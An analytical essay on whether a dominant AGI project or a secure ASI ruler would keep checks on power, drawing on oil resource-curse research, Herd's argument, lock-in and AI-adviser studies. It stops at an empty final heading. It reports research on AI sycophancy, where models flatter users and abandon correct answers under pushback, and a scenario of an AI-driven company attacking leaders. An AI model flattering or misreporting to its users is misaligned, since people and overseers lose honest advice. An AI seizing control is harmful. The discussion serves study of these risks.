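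In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed that governments with foreign oil income could grow without taxing their citizens, which left them freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents, as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation". *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) divides the process into three steps. First, oil gives the government a large income that doesn't come from taxes. Second, the ruler uses it to keep taxes low and public spending high, so fewer people demand democracy. Third, the ruler spends heavily on the armed forces to keep them loyal, and they suppress anyone who still objects. Oil income can also make a free press less worthwhile to a dictator, as in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model of media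 freedom.

Most of the research supports at least part of this account. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. The evidence is strongest that oil helps existing autocracies survive, and weaker that it turns democracies into autocracies. Ross reports that no country with high oil and gas income had become democratic since 1960. But he finds no consensus on the mechanism, so it is less certain that these rulers survived because they no longer needed taxpayers.

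Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the whole idea. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time, as Egorov and his co-authors did, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They also looked separately at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

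Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but they did find a pronounced curse from about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, the difference was fivefold.

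They also criticise Haber and Menaldo for judging the 53 countries without a comparison group. Most of the 53 became more democratic, but the rest of the world moved further towards democracy.

Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took control of the profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. During the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or negotiated much better terms, and only then could rulers use the income to lower taxes and reward supporters. If this is right, the political effect of AI will depend on who receives the income. A company that kept the profits would become less dependent on staff and investors, but its government would still need taxpayers. A government that owned the leading project, or taxed it heavily, would need taxpayers much less.

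The view can also be tested in reverse, in countries whose oil income declined. Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed 36 countries in which oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a standard index of democracy had risen by about 9 percentage points on average, relative to the trend among all the oil producers in the sample. The rise was about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Something else that happened at the same time might explain these changes, but Andersen and colleagues consider this unlikely. They also note that the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

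This result is less encouraging about AI than about oil. When oil fields run dry, rulers need their people's money again. AI would not run out in the same way, so people who had lost their bargaining power might never recover it.

Smith and Waldner doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. They argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even these are misleading examples. Some small Gulf states may have survived as separate countries only because they had oil, while similar places without it were absorbed by larger neighbours and so are missing from the comparison. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and so did Indonesia, after decades of dictatorship. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* notes that the leading theories concern the share of government revenue from sources other than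 taxes, but that research on the question has suffered from poor data.

Schmoll and Swenson conclude in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still don't agree whether the curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. This gives some support to the prediction about AI. Rulers with an independent income seem harder to remove, at least since 1980 and in some regions, but the effect is far from automatic.

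### Why even oil states need people

Rulers with oil still depend on many people. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's observation that he did not govern in alliance with any independent social class. Few people had reason to defend him when a revolution began. Oil workers went on strike in 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. The shah's oil income had made him independent of taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers. A ruler whose machines did both jobs would not have needed either group.

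Oil rulers who face a serious threat from their people may treat them better. Oman and Equatorial Guinea received similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan had reason to fear one during a long rebellion in the south of the country.

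The Omanis received hospitals and schools but no power to overrule the sultan. A dominant project could likewise share its wealth generously without accepting any check on its power. If it shared its wealth because it feared unrest, it might stop once surveillance and automated police had removed that fear.

### What Norway had before the oil

Norway is the best-known example of a country that became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Holden (2013) reports in *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway* that its economy also grew faster than those of most other industrialised countries. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 when it found its first large oil field in 1969. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* treats this as the main difference from other oil exporters, because democratic politicians are less likely than dictators to seize resources to strengthen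 their hold on power. The Gulf Research Blog adds that Norway had industrialised before it found oil.

Norway also had a competent civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that reported on the government's decisions. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) discusses the work of the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that these institutions helped the country correct bad policies and kept people from competing for special favours. Norway was already prosperous, so its government had less need for a new source of revenue.

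We can't tell from one country which of these advantages mattered, so Bhavnani and his co-authors studied about 950 Brazilian municipalities. A fixed formula sets each municipality's share of the income from offshore oil, based on its location, its population and the world oil price. Local politicians can't influence the formula, and wells far out at sea bring towns few jobs or customers. This let the researchers separate the effect of the money from that of other local conditions.

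Extra oil income helped mayors win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. Mayors in those places hired more public employees, spent more on administration and on their campaigns, and raised turnout. The theory is that mayors elsewhere found such misuse too risky because courts, legislatures and auditors would have discovered it. But even the mayors with the weakest institutions spent the money on people, because voters could still remove them.

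Some countries with less favourable histories have also avoided the worst predictions. Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, has a deeply divided society and elections in which the winner takes nearly everything. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that these features and political leaders' weak commitment to democracy explain the threats to Guyana's political system better than oil does.

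The exceptions are evidence that a new source of wealth doesn't quickly destroy checks that already work. But Norway's institutions have never been without people who could defend them. Oil has supplied only about 30% of state revenue in recent years, and the government has still needed taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers. A dominant AGI project could take over a country with equally good courts and audit offices and then no longer need the people who staffed them.

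### How dependence falls in stages

An AGI project would probably stop needing different people's cooperation at different times. The table divides this change into four stages, based partly on Forethought's scenario of a company that automates its research and then the wider economy, and finally builds an army.

| Stage | Who can still refuse | Checks that lose support |
|---|---|---|
| A lead that still needs outside help | Staff, investors, chip makers, power companies and the government | None yet |
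| Automated research | Chip makers, power companies and the government | Staff dissent, whistleblowing and internal review |
| Automated industry and force | Foreign states and rival projects that still have enough force of their own | Regulation, court orders, and refusal by workers or soldiers |
| Full dominance | Nobody outside; inside, only partners with real control of the AI | Treaties, foreign inspections and all other checks that relied on outsiders |

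In the first stage, almost anyone important can harm the project. Engineers can take their knowledge to a rival, and the government can close the project by force, so R is high for many checks.

Staff lose their influence first. Once AI does the research, they can no longer stop the work by threatening to resign. Anthropic's AI already completes a growing share of the company's research with little human supervision, which suggests that this stage has begun. Staff also lose access to information. Researchers can see what a new model can do today because they need to use it. Forethought expects that after automation only a few executives might have access to the most capable systems, in which case engineers couldn't warn the public about them.

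This also weakens the government before the project can resist it. The government can still cut off the electricity, but it may not know that it should. Regulators would need their own access to the models and to records of the company's computing use. If they relied on company staff to warn them, they could lose those warnings just as the danger increased.

In the third stage, the project no longer needs workers or soldiers. Forethought cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. In its scenario, a company replaces its own employees, invents years' worth of new technology within months and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones, which attack political and military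 leaders. The company had no army when the government acted, but its factories could already build one faster than the government could respond, so the government had lost the power to enforce its regulations before the attack began.

A government project has armed forces from the beginning, so it would reach this stage by replacing the people who might refuse to use them with machines. Once a president's orders go straight to machines, judges and legislators can still declare an order illegal, but no soldiers are left to act on the ruling. Foreign governments may keep their influence for longer, especially if they have nuclear weapons that the project can't disable.

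In the final stage, the project can defeat or ignore every outsider. Its leader may still depend on partners with real control over the AI, or on AI systems that refuse some orders and that no single person can retrain. If the leader depends on neither, no one can punish the leader for removing a check, and R is zero.

R need not fall steadily between these stages, because people who do the only step not yet automated can still halt the whole job. For example, a chip factory that was automated except for one team of specialists couldn't run without them until they were replaced. If a stoppage cost the project 120 a year and replacing the team took a year, their refusal would cost 120. If AI could learn their work in a month, their refusal would cost 10. The factory would need the team just as much on the day they walked out, but they would have much less bargaining power.

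Leaders have a reason to start by automating the jobs of the people with the most power to refuse. The project may therefore be trying hardest to replace those people, and they would do better to bargain while replacing them would still take a long time.

### When losing cooperation is not enough to end a check

Dominance changes K, the cost of restraint, as well as R. The following example uses illustrative numbers for an independent safety review that can delay the release of a new AI system.

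| Situation | R | p | H | pH | K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project is racing others and needs outside help | 50 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 30 | Kept: 70 is more than 30 |
| It no longer needs anyone's cooperation | 0 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 30 | Dropped: 20 is less than 30 |
| The race has ended too | 0 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 10 | Kept: 20 is more than 10 |
| AI advice now prevents most of the same mistakes | 0 | 0.01 | 400 | 4 | 10 | Dropped: 4 is less than 10 |

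At first the leaders would keep the review even if it never found a mistake, because outsiders value it at more than it costs. Once those outsiders lose their influence, the review's only benefit to the leaders is preventing an expected loss of 20. It costs them 30, so they abolish it, as we would expect from the argument about automated labour.

But much of the 30 came from the race. If a project has a three-month lead, a month-long review uses up a third of it. Without a rival, the same review only makes the leaders wait a month longer for the new system's benefits, which is one six-hundredth of the time in power for someone who expects to rule for 50 years. In the third row, the end of the race has reduced K to 10, and the review is worth keeping even though nobody can force the leaders to keep it. The loss of R therefore doesn't by itself determine whether they would drop the review,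 because dominance also means they lose less from delay.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries racing to build superintelligence would move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable, and might choose faster but more dangerous methods. Speed and secrecy would also leave too little time for political oversight. They conclude that countries should agree not to race. If a race happened anyway and one project won, these particular reasons for neglecting safety would become much weaker.

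The result reverses again in the fourth row, where the leaders' own AI catches most of the mistakes that the review used to catch. The review then lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so its error value falls to 4 and even a minor delay is no longer worthwhile. AI advice might not be that reliable, but the leaders would act on what they believed about it.

The end of the race reduces only part of K. Suppose that 22 of the original 30 came from delay and lost opportunities, and 8 from the risk that the reviewers would use their power against the leaders. Victory might reduce the first part to 2 but leave the second at 8, which gives the 10 in the table. For a different check, the second part could be the larger one. A free election takes little of a leader's time, but it may end the leader's career, and winning a race against other projects would not reduce that risk.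 Because victory mainly reduces the harm from delay, it is a better reason to expect safety reviews to survive than to expect elections to. Katzke and Futerman fear that, even if a superintelligence remained under control, democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people controlling the AI.

### The danger before the race is over

The leaders may abolish the review before delay becomes less harmful to them. The project could automate its research while rivals were still close behind, and would then need its staff less just as each week became more valuable. In the example, R might fall from 50 to 20 and K might rise from 30 to 60. With pH still at 20, the review would be worth 40 to the leaders, less than the 60 they would lose from the delay, so they would abolish it before the race ended.

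After winning, the leaders would have reason to bring the review back, since its benefit would again be 20 and its downside only 10. But restoring a check is harder than keeping it. The reviewers might have left, and their knowledge of the systems would be out of date. The leaders, by then used to working without interference, would also have to give new people the power to delay them. If no disaster had occurred in the meantime, they might decide they had never needed a review, although they could have just been lucky.

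A review that slows the project less during the race is more likely to last until the end. Forethought similarly argues that security measures are harder to justify removing if they barely slow researchers down. In the example, a faster review with K at 35 instead of 60 would survive the most intense part of the race, because K would be below the 40 that the review would still be worth. Its designers could speed it up by preparing tests in advance, or by letting low-risk work continue while the reviewers examined the rest.

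Forethought gives other reasons why even removable checks might last. Some leaders may be opportunists who would seize power if given the chance but would not work to create one, so a modest obstacle could stop them. Removing shared decision-making or public reporting would also hurt other powerful people, who could resist together. Their resistance would be strongest early on, while they still control something the project needs. A leader's unwillingness to work for a chance at power could protect the checks for longer, but it depends on the leader's character, and whoever wins an intense race for power may be less likely than most people to pass up an opportunity.

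## The view that a secure ruler needs few checks

Once a leader needs nobody's help, everyone else's fate depends mainly on what the leader wants. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that a ruler whose power was completely secure would probably treat people well and become a better person over time. The argument assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) reliably does what the ruler intends.

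### Why security might make a ruler kinder

Herd thinks competing for power has corrupted people more than having it. No past ruler could prevent his own death, and a king who lost his throne might also see his family tortured or killed. In Herd's view, circumstances largely determine how people behave and gradually change their characters too. If fear and rivalry made rulers worse, a ruler who faced neither should improve.

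Scarcity and bad information also caused much of the suffering under past rulers. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for the rubber trade. Russian nobles would have become poor if they had freed their serfs, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced ruin. In the Soviet Union, the party chief of the Ryazan region promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have all the rubber and meat he wanted, and would know in advance what such policies would lead to.

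Herd gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gained control of superintelligence and kept it for as long as he wanted. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control, and describes both estimates as very uncertain guesses. Herd would rather slow AI development down, and thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, especially if a democratic system directed it. But Herd considers a single ruler less dangerous than many people having AI that could invent new weapons, because Herd fears that one of them would eventually use it to attack the rest.

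Some of the historical evidence is thin. Herd's account of serfdom comes entirely from asking two AI models about it. Herd also believes that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, but acknowledges that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. There were many such deaths, and better information would not have prevented them. The Soviet government, for example, kept exporting grain in 1932 and 1933 while millions of its people starved.

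Beliefs can also make rulers cruel. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in which about 200,000 of them died. The pope wanted to eliminate a heresy, though the nobles who fought wanted land. A secure and wealthy ruler might still think it his duty to save people from the wrong religion or way of life, and superintelligence would make him much more able to act on that belief.

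### Generosity at almost no cost

If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1% of its output would be ten times what the world produces today, or about $140,000 a year for everyone alive. Herd observes that most people give at least a little to strangers, and a ruler who controlled that economy could make everyone else wealthy without noticing the difference.

A ruler needs to care about other people only slightly to be generous, but a ruler who cares only slightly may also hurt them for a small benefit. Suppose he considers other people's gains and losses one-thousandth as important as his own. He will give up 1 unit of wealth if it brings others 2,000. He will also build a palace worth 1 to him even if it means demolishing a town whose people would lose 500. A court could stop the demolition without reducing his gifts, so even a generous ruler's subjects would be better off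 with one.

A reader makes a similar objection in a comment on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, comparing the argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argues that people who hurt others for a little profit or pleasure are what we normally mean by evil. Herd replies that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that such a ruler would have no need for profit. But the ruler could still be motivated by pleasure, status or beliefs.

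A ruler who could create new minds might also prefer to spend his wealth on them rather than on the existing population, and might want the Earth's land and energy for them. American settlers similarly drove out Native Americans because they wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. Herd thinks there would be enough for everyone, since nobody could enjoy whole galaxies alone. This is plausible if the ruler wants comfort, but less so if he wants as many copies as possible of some ideal being.

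### Whom a fearless ruler would listen to

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a frightened dictator chooses incompetent advisers because competent ones are more likely to betray him, so a ruler with nothing to fear should choose competent ones. In the earlier example, if the leader's chance of being vulnerable fell from 25% to 1%, the better adviser would betray him only for a reward above 111, instead of 4.3. No opponent in the example could realistically offer that much, so the leader could safely appoint the best people available.

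Their model covers the ruler's fear of his advisers, but advisers also fear the ruler and want favours from him. The Ryazan party chief made his absurd promise to please Khrushchev, not as part of a plot against him. People who depended on one man for everything they had would be under even more pressure to flatter him. The ruler might therefore rely on AI for honest advice, if it could do the work of independent reviewers.

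A secure ruler would have little reason to silence his critics, since they couldn't threaten him. In the comparison R + pH > K, the downside of letting them speak (K) would be close to zero, so even a small chance of learning something useful would justify it. Herd expects most such rulers to allow free speech, partly because controlling people's thoughts is so obviously evil.

A secure ruler would have reason to reject a court that could overrule him. He is fearless only while nobody can remove or restrain him, so a binding check would bring back some of the insecurity that Herd blames for cruelty. Herd also thinks that someone who already held secure power would be unlikely to commit himself to a fixed future path or set of ethical rules, because he would be giving up freedom. This ruler might listen to everyone but would remain free to ignore them. If he inherited a binding check from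 an earlier period, he could abolish it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove such limits when they become inconvenient.

Even the critics' freedom of speech might not last. A ruler who feared no rebellion could still worry about what people thought of him, as many safe and wealthy people do. He could try to earn their admiration by governing well, or use AI to make them admire him. Herd thinks using AI this way would defeat the purpose, since people want approval that others give freely, but many past rulers seem to have enjoyed applause they knew was compulsory.

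### What kind of person would rule

Even if most people would rule kindly, the person who ends up with this much power may not be typical. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people willing to seize power over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Some would also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson accepts part of Herd's reasoning, though, because such people often do harm to get something else, and would have less need to once they had secure power and plenty of everything.

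Herd's estimate of a horrible outcome depends heavily on how strong this selection is. If 1% of people are irredeemably cruel and they are ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control, the chance of a cruel ruler is about 9%. If they are thirty times as likely, it rises to 23%. Herd thinks powerful people are only modestly worse than average, partly because people often gain power by earning others' trust. This might well be true of an elected president who took over an AGI project, but probably not of someone who seized the project in a coup.

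Davidson also suggests that whether someone seizes power depends less on his long-term goals than on how much he respects the law and other people's freedom. So someone with generous plans for humanity but little respect for rules that get in his way could seize power. Seizures of power may therefore select more strongly against people who would keep binding checks than against people who would be kind.

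The ruler may also change once he has power. In the debate for which Herd wrote the essay, the other side argued that subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute. Leopold II ruled Belgium together with a parliament, but owned the Congo as his private property. The rubber trade gave him a reason to exploit people, but it doesn't explain why he could treat the Congolese so much worse than the Belgians, who had institutions to protect them.

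Famines offer similar evidence. India suffered repeated famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed at least two million people. Independent India has had no famine on that scale. Better harvests and transport helped, but Indian governments also had to face voters and newspapers, which gave them good reason to act on early reports of hunger.

Absolute power may also remove the safeguard of ordinary social pressure. Most people behave decently partly because others reward kindness and punish cruelty, and many eventually come to want what others approve of. A ruler who depended on no one would escape this pressure, so selfish desires that it had held in check might grow. But he would also no longer need to be cruel to stay in power and then invent excuses for it.

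We can't tell from history which effect would be stronger, because no ruler has ever had the security Herd imagines. The nearest cases, such as Leopold in the Congo, combine great power over others with some remaining fear, greed or rivalry. Herd discounts them for this reason. But they are the only examples we have of people who could do almost anything to others without suffering for it, and many of them behaved terribly.

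### Long reflection and permanent mistakes

Herd doesn't expect the ruler to be wise at first. He imagines the ruler reflecting for decades or centuries, with honest AI to advise him and critics calling him a tyrant and a buffoon. The ruler would probably ask the AI whether the critics had a point. He could tell the AI to be gentler, but Herd thinks he would remember having done so, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice.

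Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* is less optimistic, because moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and a dictator would not have to defend his or even hear opposing ones. Herd acknowledges that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, which could lead a ruler to ask for flattery. A comfortable life might also give him little reason to examine himself, since people often do so only when something has gone wrong.

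Having centuries to reflect helps only if the ruler remains willing to change his mind. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that he begins a serious re-examination of his values and a 1% chance that he does something that rules one out for good, such as ordering the AI never to contradict him. The chance that he ever begins one is then no more than about two-thirds, however long he lives. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences directly, so a religious ruler could make himself unable to doubt his faith.

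Reflection may also lead different people to different conclusions. Herd, though, expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, a concern for everyone's welfare and freedom, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* likewise says that even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of creating a mostly great future if, under the right conditions, the dictator would discover what is truly valuable and feel moved to pursue it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out, however, that if there are no objective moral facts, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to end in the same place.

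A ruler can therefore be kind and still make a terrible mistake that nobody else can correct. Herd gives the example of a basically good ruler who never recognises that some AI systems are conscious and deserve moral consideration. He might make every human rich while billions of conscious machines suffered. If he refused to reconsider, the machines could not appeal to a court, and people who pitied them could only try to persuade him. Herd's high estimate of the chance of a good outcome depends on the ruler correcting such errors voluntarily.

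Some philosophers would object even if Herd's ruler made no mistakes. Philip Pettit defines freedom as not living under another's arbitrary power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Herd's ruler might let his subjects do almost anything, but they could not keep that liberty if he decided to take it back.

### How AGI could make a ruler's goals permanent

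Past rulers couldn't control what happened after they died, because their successors had different goals and written instructions didn't cover new situations. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove both obstacles. A ruler could preserve a detailed copy of his mind, if the technology allowed it, or train an AI to understand his goals thoroughly. When new questions came up, his government could consult the copy or the AI instead of arguing about what he would have wanted.

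Computers can store information like this with almost no errors. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three independent copies will fail about 0.03% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy in it. A ruler would therefore keep copies in many parts of the world, so that only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

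Storing goals accurately doesn't guarantee that AI will keep following them. A system that manages an economy has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- The government could regularly reset AI systems to an earlier version that it had already tested.
- Systems that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
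- For important decisions, the government could wake several copies of the original mind and give each one the evidence in a different order. If they disagreed, the way it had presented the case might be influencing the answer.

A very cautious ruler could also forbid questions that made the copies doubt their original principles. In the extreme case, he could halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology, so that his government never faced a problem it hadn't already considered. Incoherent values could then last indefinitely because nobody was free to examine them.

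The government would also have to survive its enemies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Invasions, coups and revolts also bring rulers down, but a world government with loyal AI soldiers would have no foreign enemies and little to fear from its own people. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival army.

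Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution could probably pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are less sure that it could rule out every source of change in its AI systems' values, and an alien civilisation might overpower it. They also assume that someone solves the alignment problem, at least for AI of roughly human ability. An institution with no competitors could use alignment methods that are too slow or expensive for a company in a race.

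A ruler might reach this point without deciding to rule forever. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a ruler's risk of losing power stayed at 1% a year, he would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk started at 1% a year but halved every decade, he would have about an 82% chance of never losing power.

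Forethought expects that a future dictator could design new AI beings, and perhaps influence the biology of future children, so that they sincerely supported him. He would then hardly need surveillance or police, and he could let people speak freely because eventually no one would criticize him.

### Why a doubtful ruler would keep the option to change course

A ruler who isn't sure what he ought to want has good reason not to fix his goals forever. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that his plan for the future is right and worth 100, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and worth only 20. Making it permanent now has an expected value of 84. Waiting for a review that would find and correct a mistake nine times in ten raises that to 98.4. Waiting has its own dangers, but a ruler with centuries ahead of him could accept a long delay.

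He could keep this option without making everything uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People unsure of their long-term goals could still agree to protect the conditions for deciding well. For example, a ruler might have AI permanently prevent war and dictatorship by anyone else but leave most other questions open.

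A ruler who is unsure of his values can keep his options open without letting anyone else choose among them. Sharing power might seem to reduce his options, because he may not be able to take it back. He could introduce democracy in a hundred years if he decided then that it was best, but if he introduced it now and later thought it a mistake, the voters might not let him undo it. So uncertainty about his values could make him hold on to power more tightly.

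As with any veto, other people's power to overrule him would benefit him only if he expected to reject corrections he ought to accept. In the example above, suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that he would refuse to admit a mistake the review found. A council that could force him to change course would then be worth 1.44 to him, on the same scale as before. But the council might also force him to abandon a plan that was right, and if he thought the chance of this was more than about 2%, he would be better off without it. If he expected to reject half of all valid corrections, he would accept a risk of up to 11%. Few people who have just won control of the world are likely to think their judgement is that poor.

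Such a person could also protect himself from his future stubbornness, without trusting anyone else, by preserving a copy of his present mind and giving it a veto over what he did later. That might stop him from becoming crueller or more vain, but the copy would share all his present blind spots, including any failure to see that some machines could suffer.

A better reason for the ruler to let others keep some independence is that he needs people with different values and experiences to discover mistakes he already makes. They would have to be free to investigate and argue with one another, and he would have to avoid designing them to agree with him. His view of ethics might affect how seriously he took them. If he believed in objective moral facts, widespread disagreement would be some evidence that he was wrong. If he thought morality was only what each person would want after reflection,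 he might see no reason to care that others had reached different conclusions.

The strongest check that the ruler's uncertainty could justify is probably a right to delay irreversible decisions, for the same reasons that a leader might accept a temporary emergency pause but refuse a permanent veto. An assembly might be able to postpone for ten years any plan to alter the ruler's own mind, design a new population or give away other star systems, since that delay would hardly matter to someone who expected to live for thousands of years.

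This delay would bind the ruler only if he couldn't cancel it when it became inconvenient. No human court could stop him from cancelling it, but he could order his AI to enforce the delay even against him and to refuse any retraining that would remove it. The technology that could make his goals permanent could therefore also hold him to a commitment. Herd predicts that secure rulers won't give up their freedom, which suggests that few would issue such an order, although a delay would restrict them much less than a permanent rule.

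## Whether AI advisers can replace independent review

A leader who needs nobody's cooperation has only one selfish reason left to keep independent reviewers, which is that they might catch a mistake that would hurt him. If his own AI catches the same mistakes, he no longer has that reason. The view that restraint benefits even the strongest actor therefore depends on outsiders finding mistakes that AI misses, while Herd's secure ruler can do without outsiders only because his AI gives him honest advice.

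The reviewers' value to the leader depends on how many mistakes they catch that the AI misses. In the earlier example of a safety review, if the AI catches 80% of the mistakes that the reviewers would have caught, the review's error value falls from 20 to 4, which is less than the 10 the leader loses by being restrained. If the AI catches only 20%, because it tends to agree with him, the error value is still 16, so he keeps the review.

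### What AI advisers could do better

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a competent adviser may lie because the leader's opponent offers a reward. An AI adviser has no use for a government post and no career to lose by offending the leader. The leader can tell one copy to defend a plan and another to attack it, without revealing which side he favours.

AI could also make review much quicker. Forethought expects that AI companies could run millions of copies of an expert-level system, each able to do at least a month's thinking in a day. A review that takes outside experts a month might then take a day, and the leader's plans would stay secret.

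AI already finds mistakes that experts miss. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one each time.

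*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports another such case. Experts re-graded models' answers on six physics benchmarks, and faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. In many cases, the model was right and the official solution was wrong.

A leader could reasonably conclude that AI should check his experts' work, but it is less clear that he could dismiss the experts. The errors in *TheoPhysEval* came to light because two separately produced answers disagreed and people then worked out which was right. Without web access, Astra also wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible to solve. Such physics problems have definite answers, whereas a leader who asks whether to invade a country has no solution to compare with the AI's advice.

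### Advisers that agree with the user

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI would reinforce autocrats' delusions. Fear and censorship distort the information an autocracy collects, so a system that learned from it would repeat the regime's errors and make them look objective. Researchers have since found a more direct problem, *sycophancy*, which is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear.

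*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 online forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Forum readers had voted that each writer was in the wrong. The models' answers contradicted that verdict 51% of the time. In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

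Developers train AI models using ratings of how helpful people find the answers. A leader who rewarded the answers he found most helpful could therefore unintentionally train an AI adviser to flatter him, even though it had nothing to fear from him.

But a flattering adviser may still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Most of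 the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to drive people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. The more sycophantic chatbot helped less than the ordinary one and users liked it less, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. So the 2022 prediction was too simple, at least for ordinary users of commercial models. A dominant leader is in a different position, because he can have the model retrained until he likes its answers, and his engineers may be afraid to tell him they have done so. The experiment compared AI advice with no advice, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with independent reviewers.

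A leader who argues back may weaken the advice further. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), accuracy fell by 11% and 7% in two versions of a test where users suggested a wrong answer, and by 34% when the suggestion came with a justification written by a model. Leaders usually have reasons for their plans, and they can use AI to write more persuasive ones.

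### Why checking only bad news makes flattery worse

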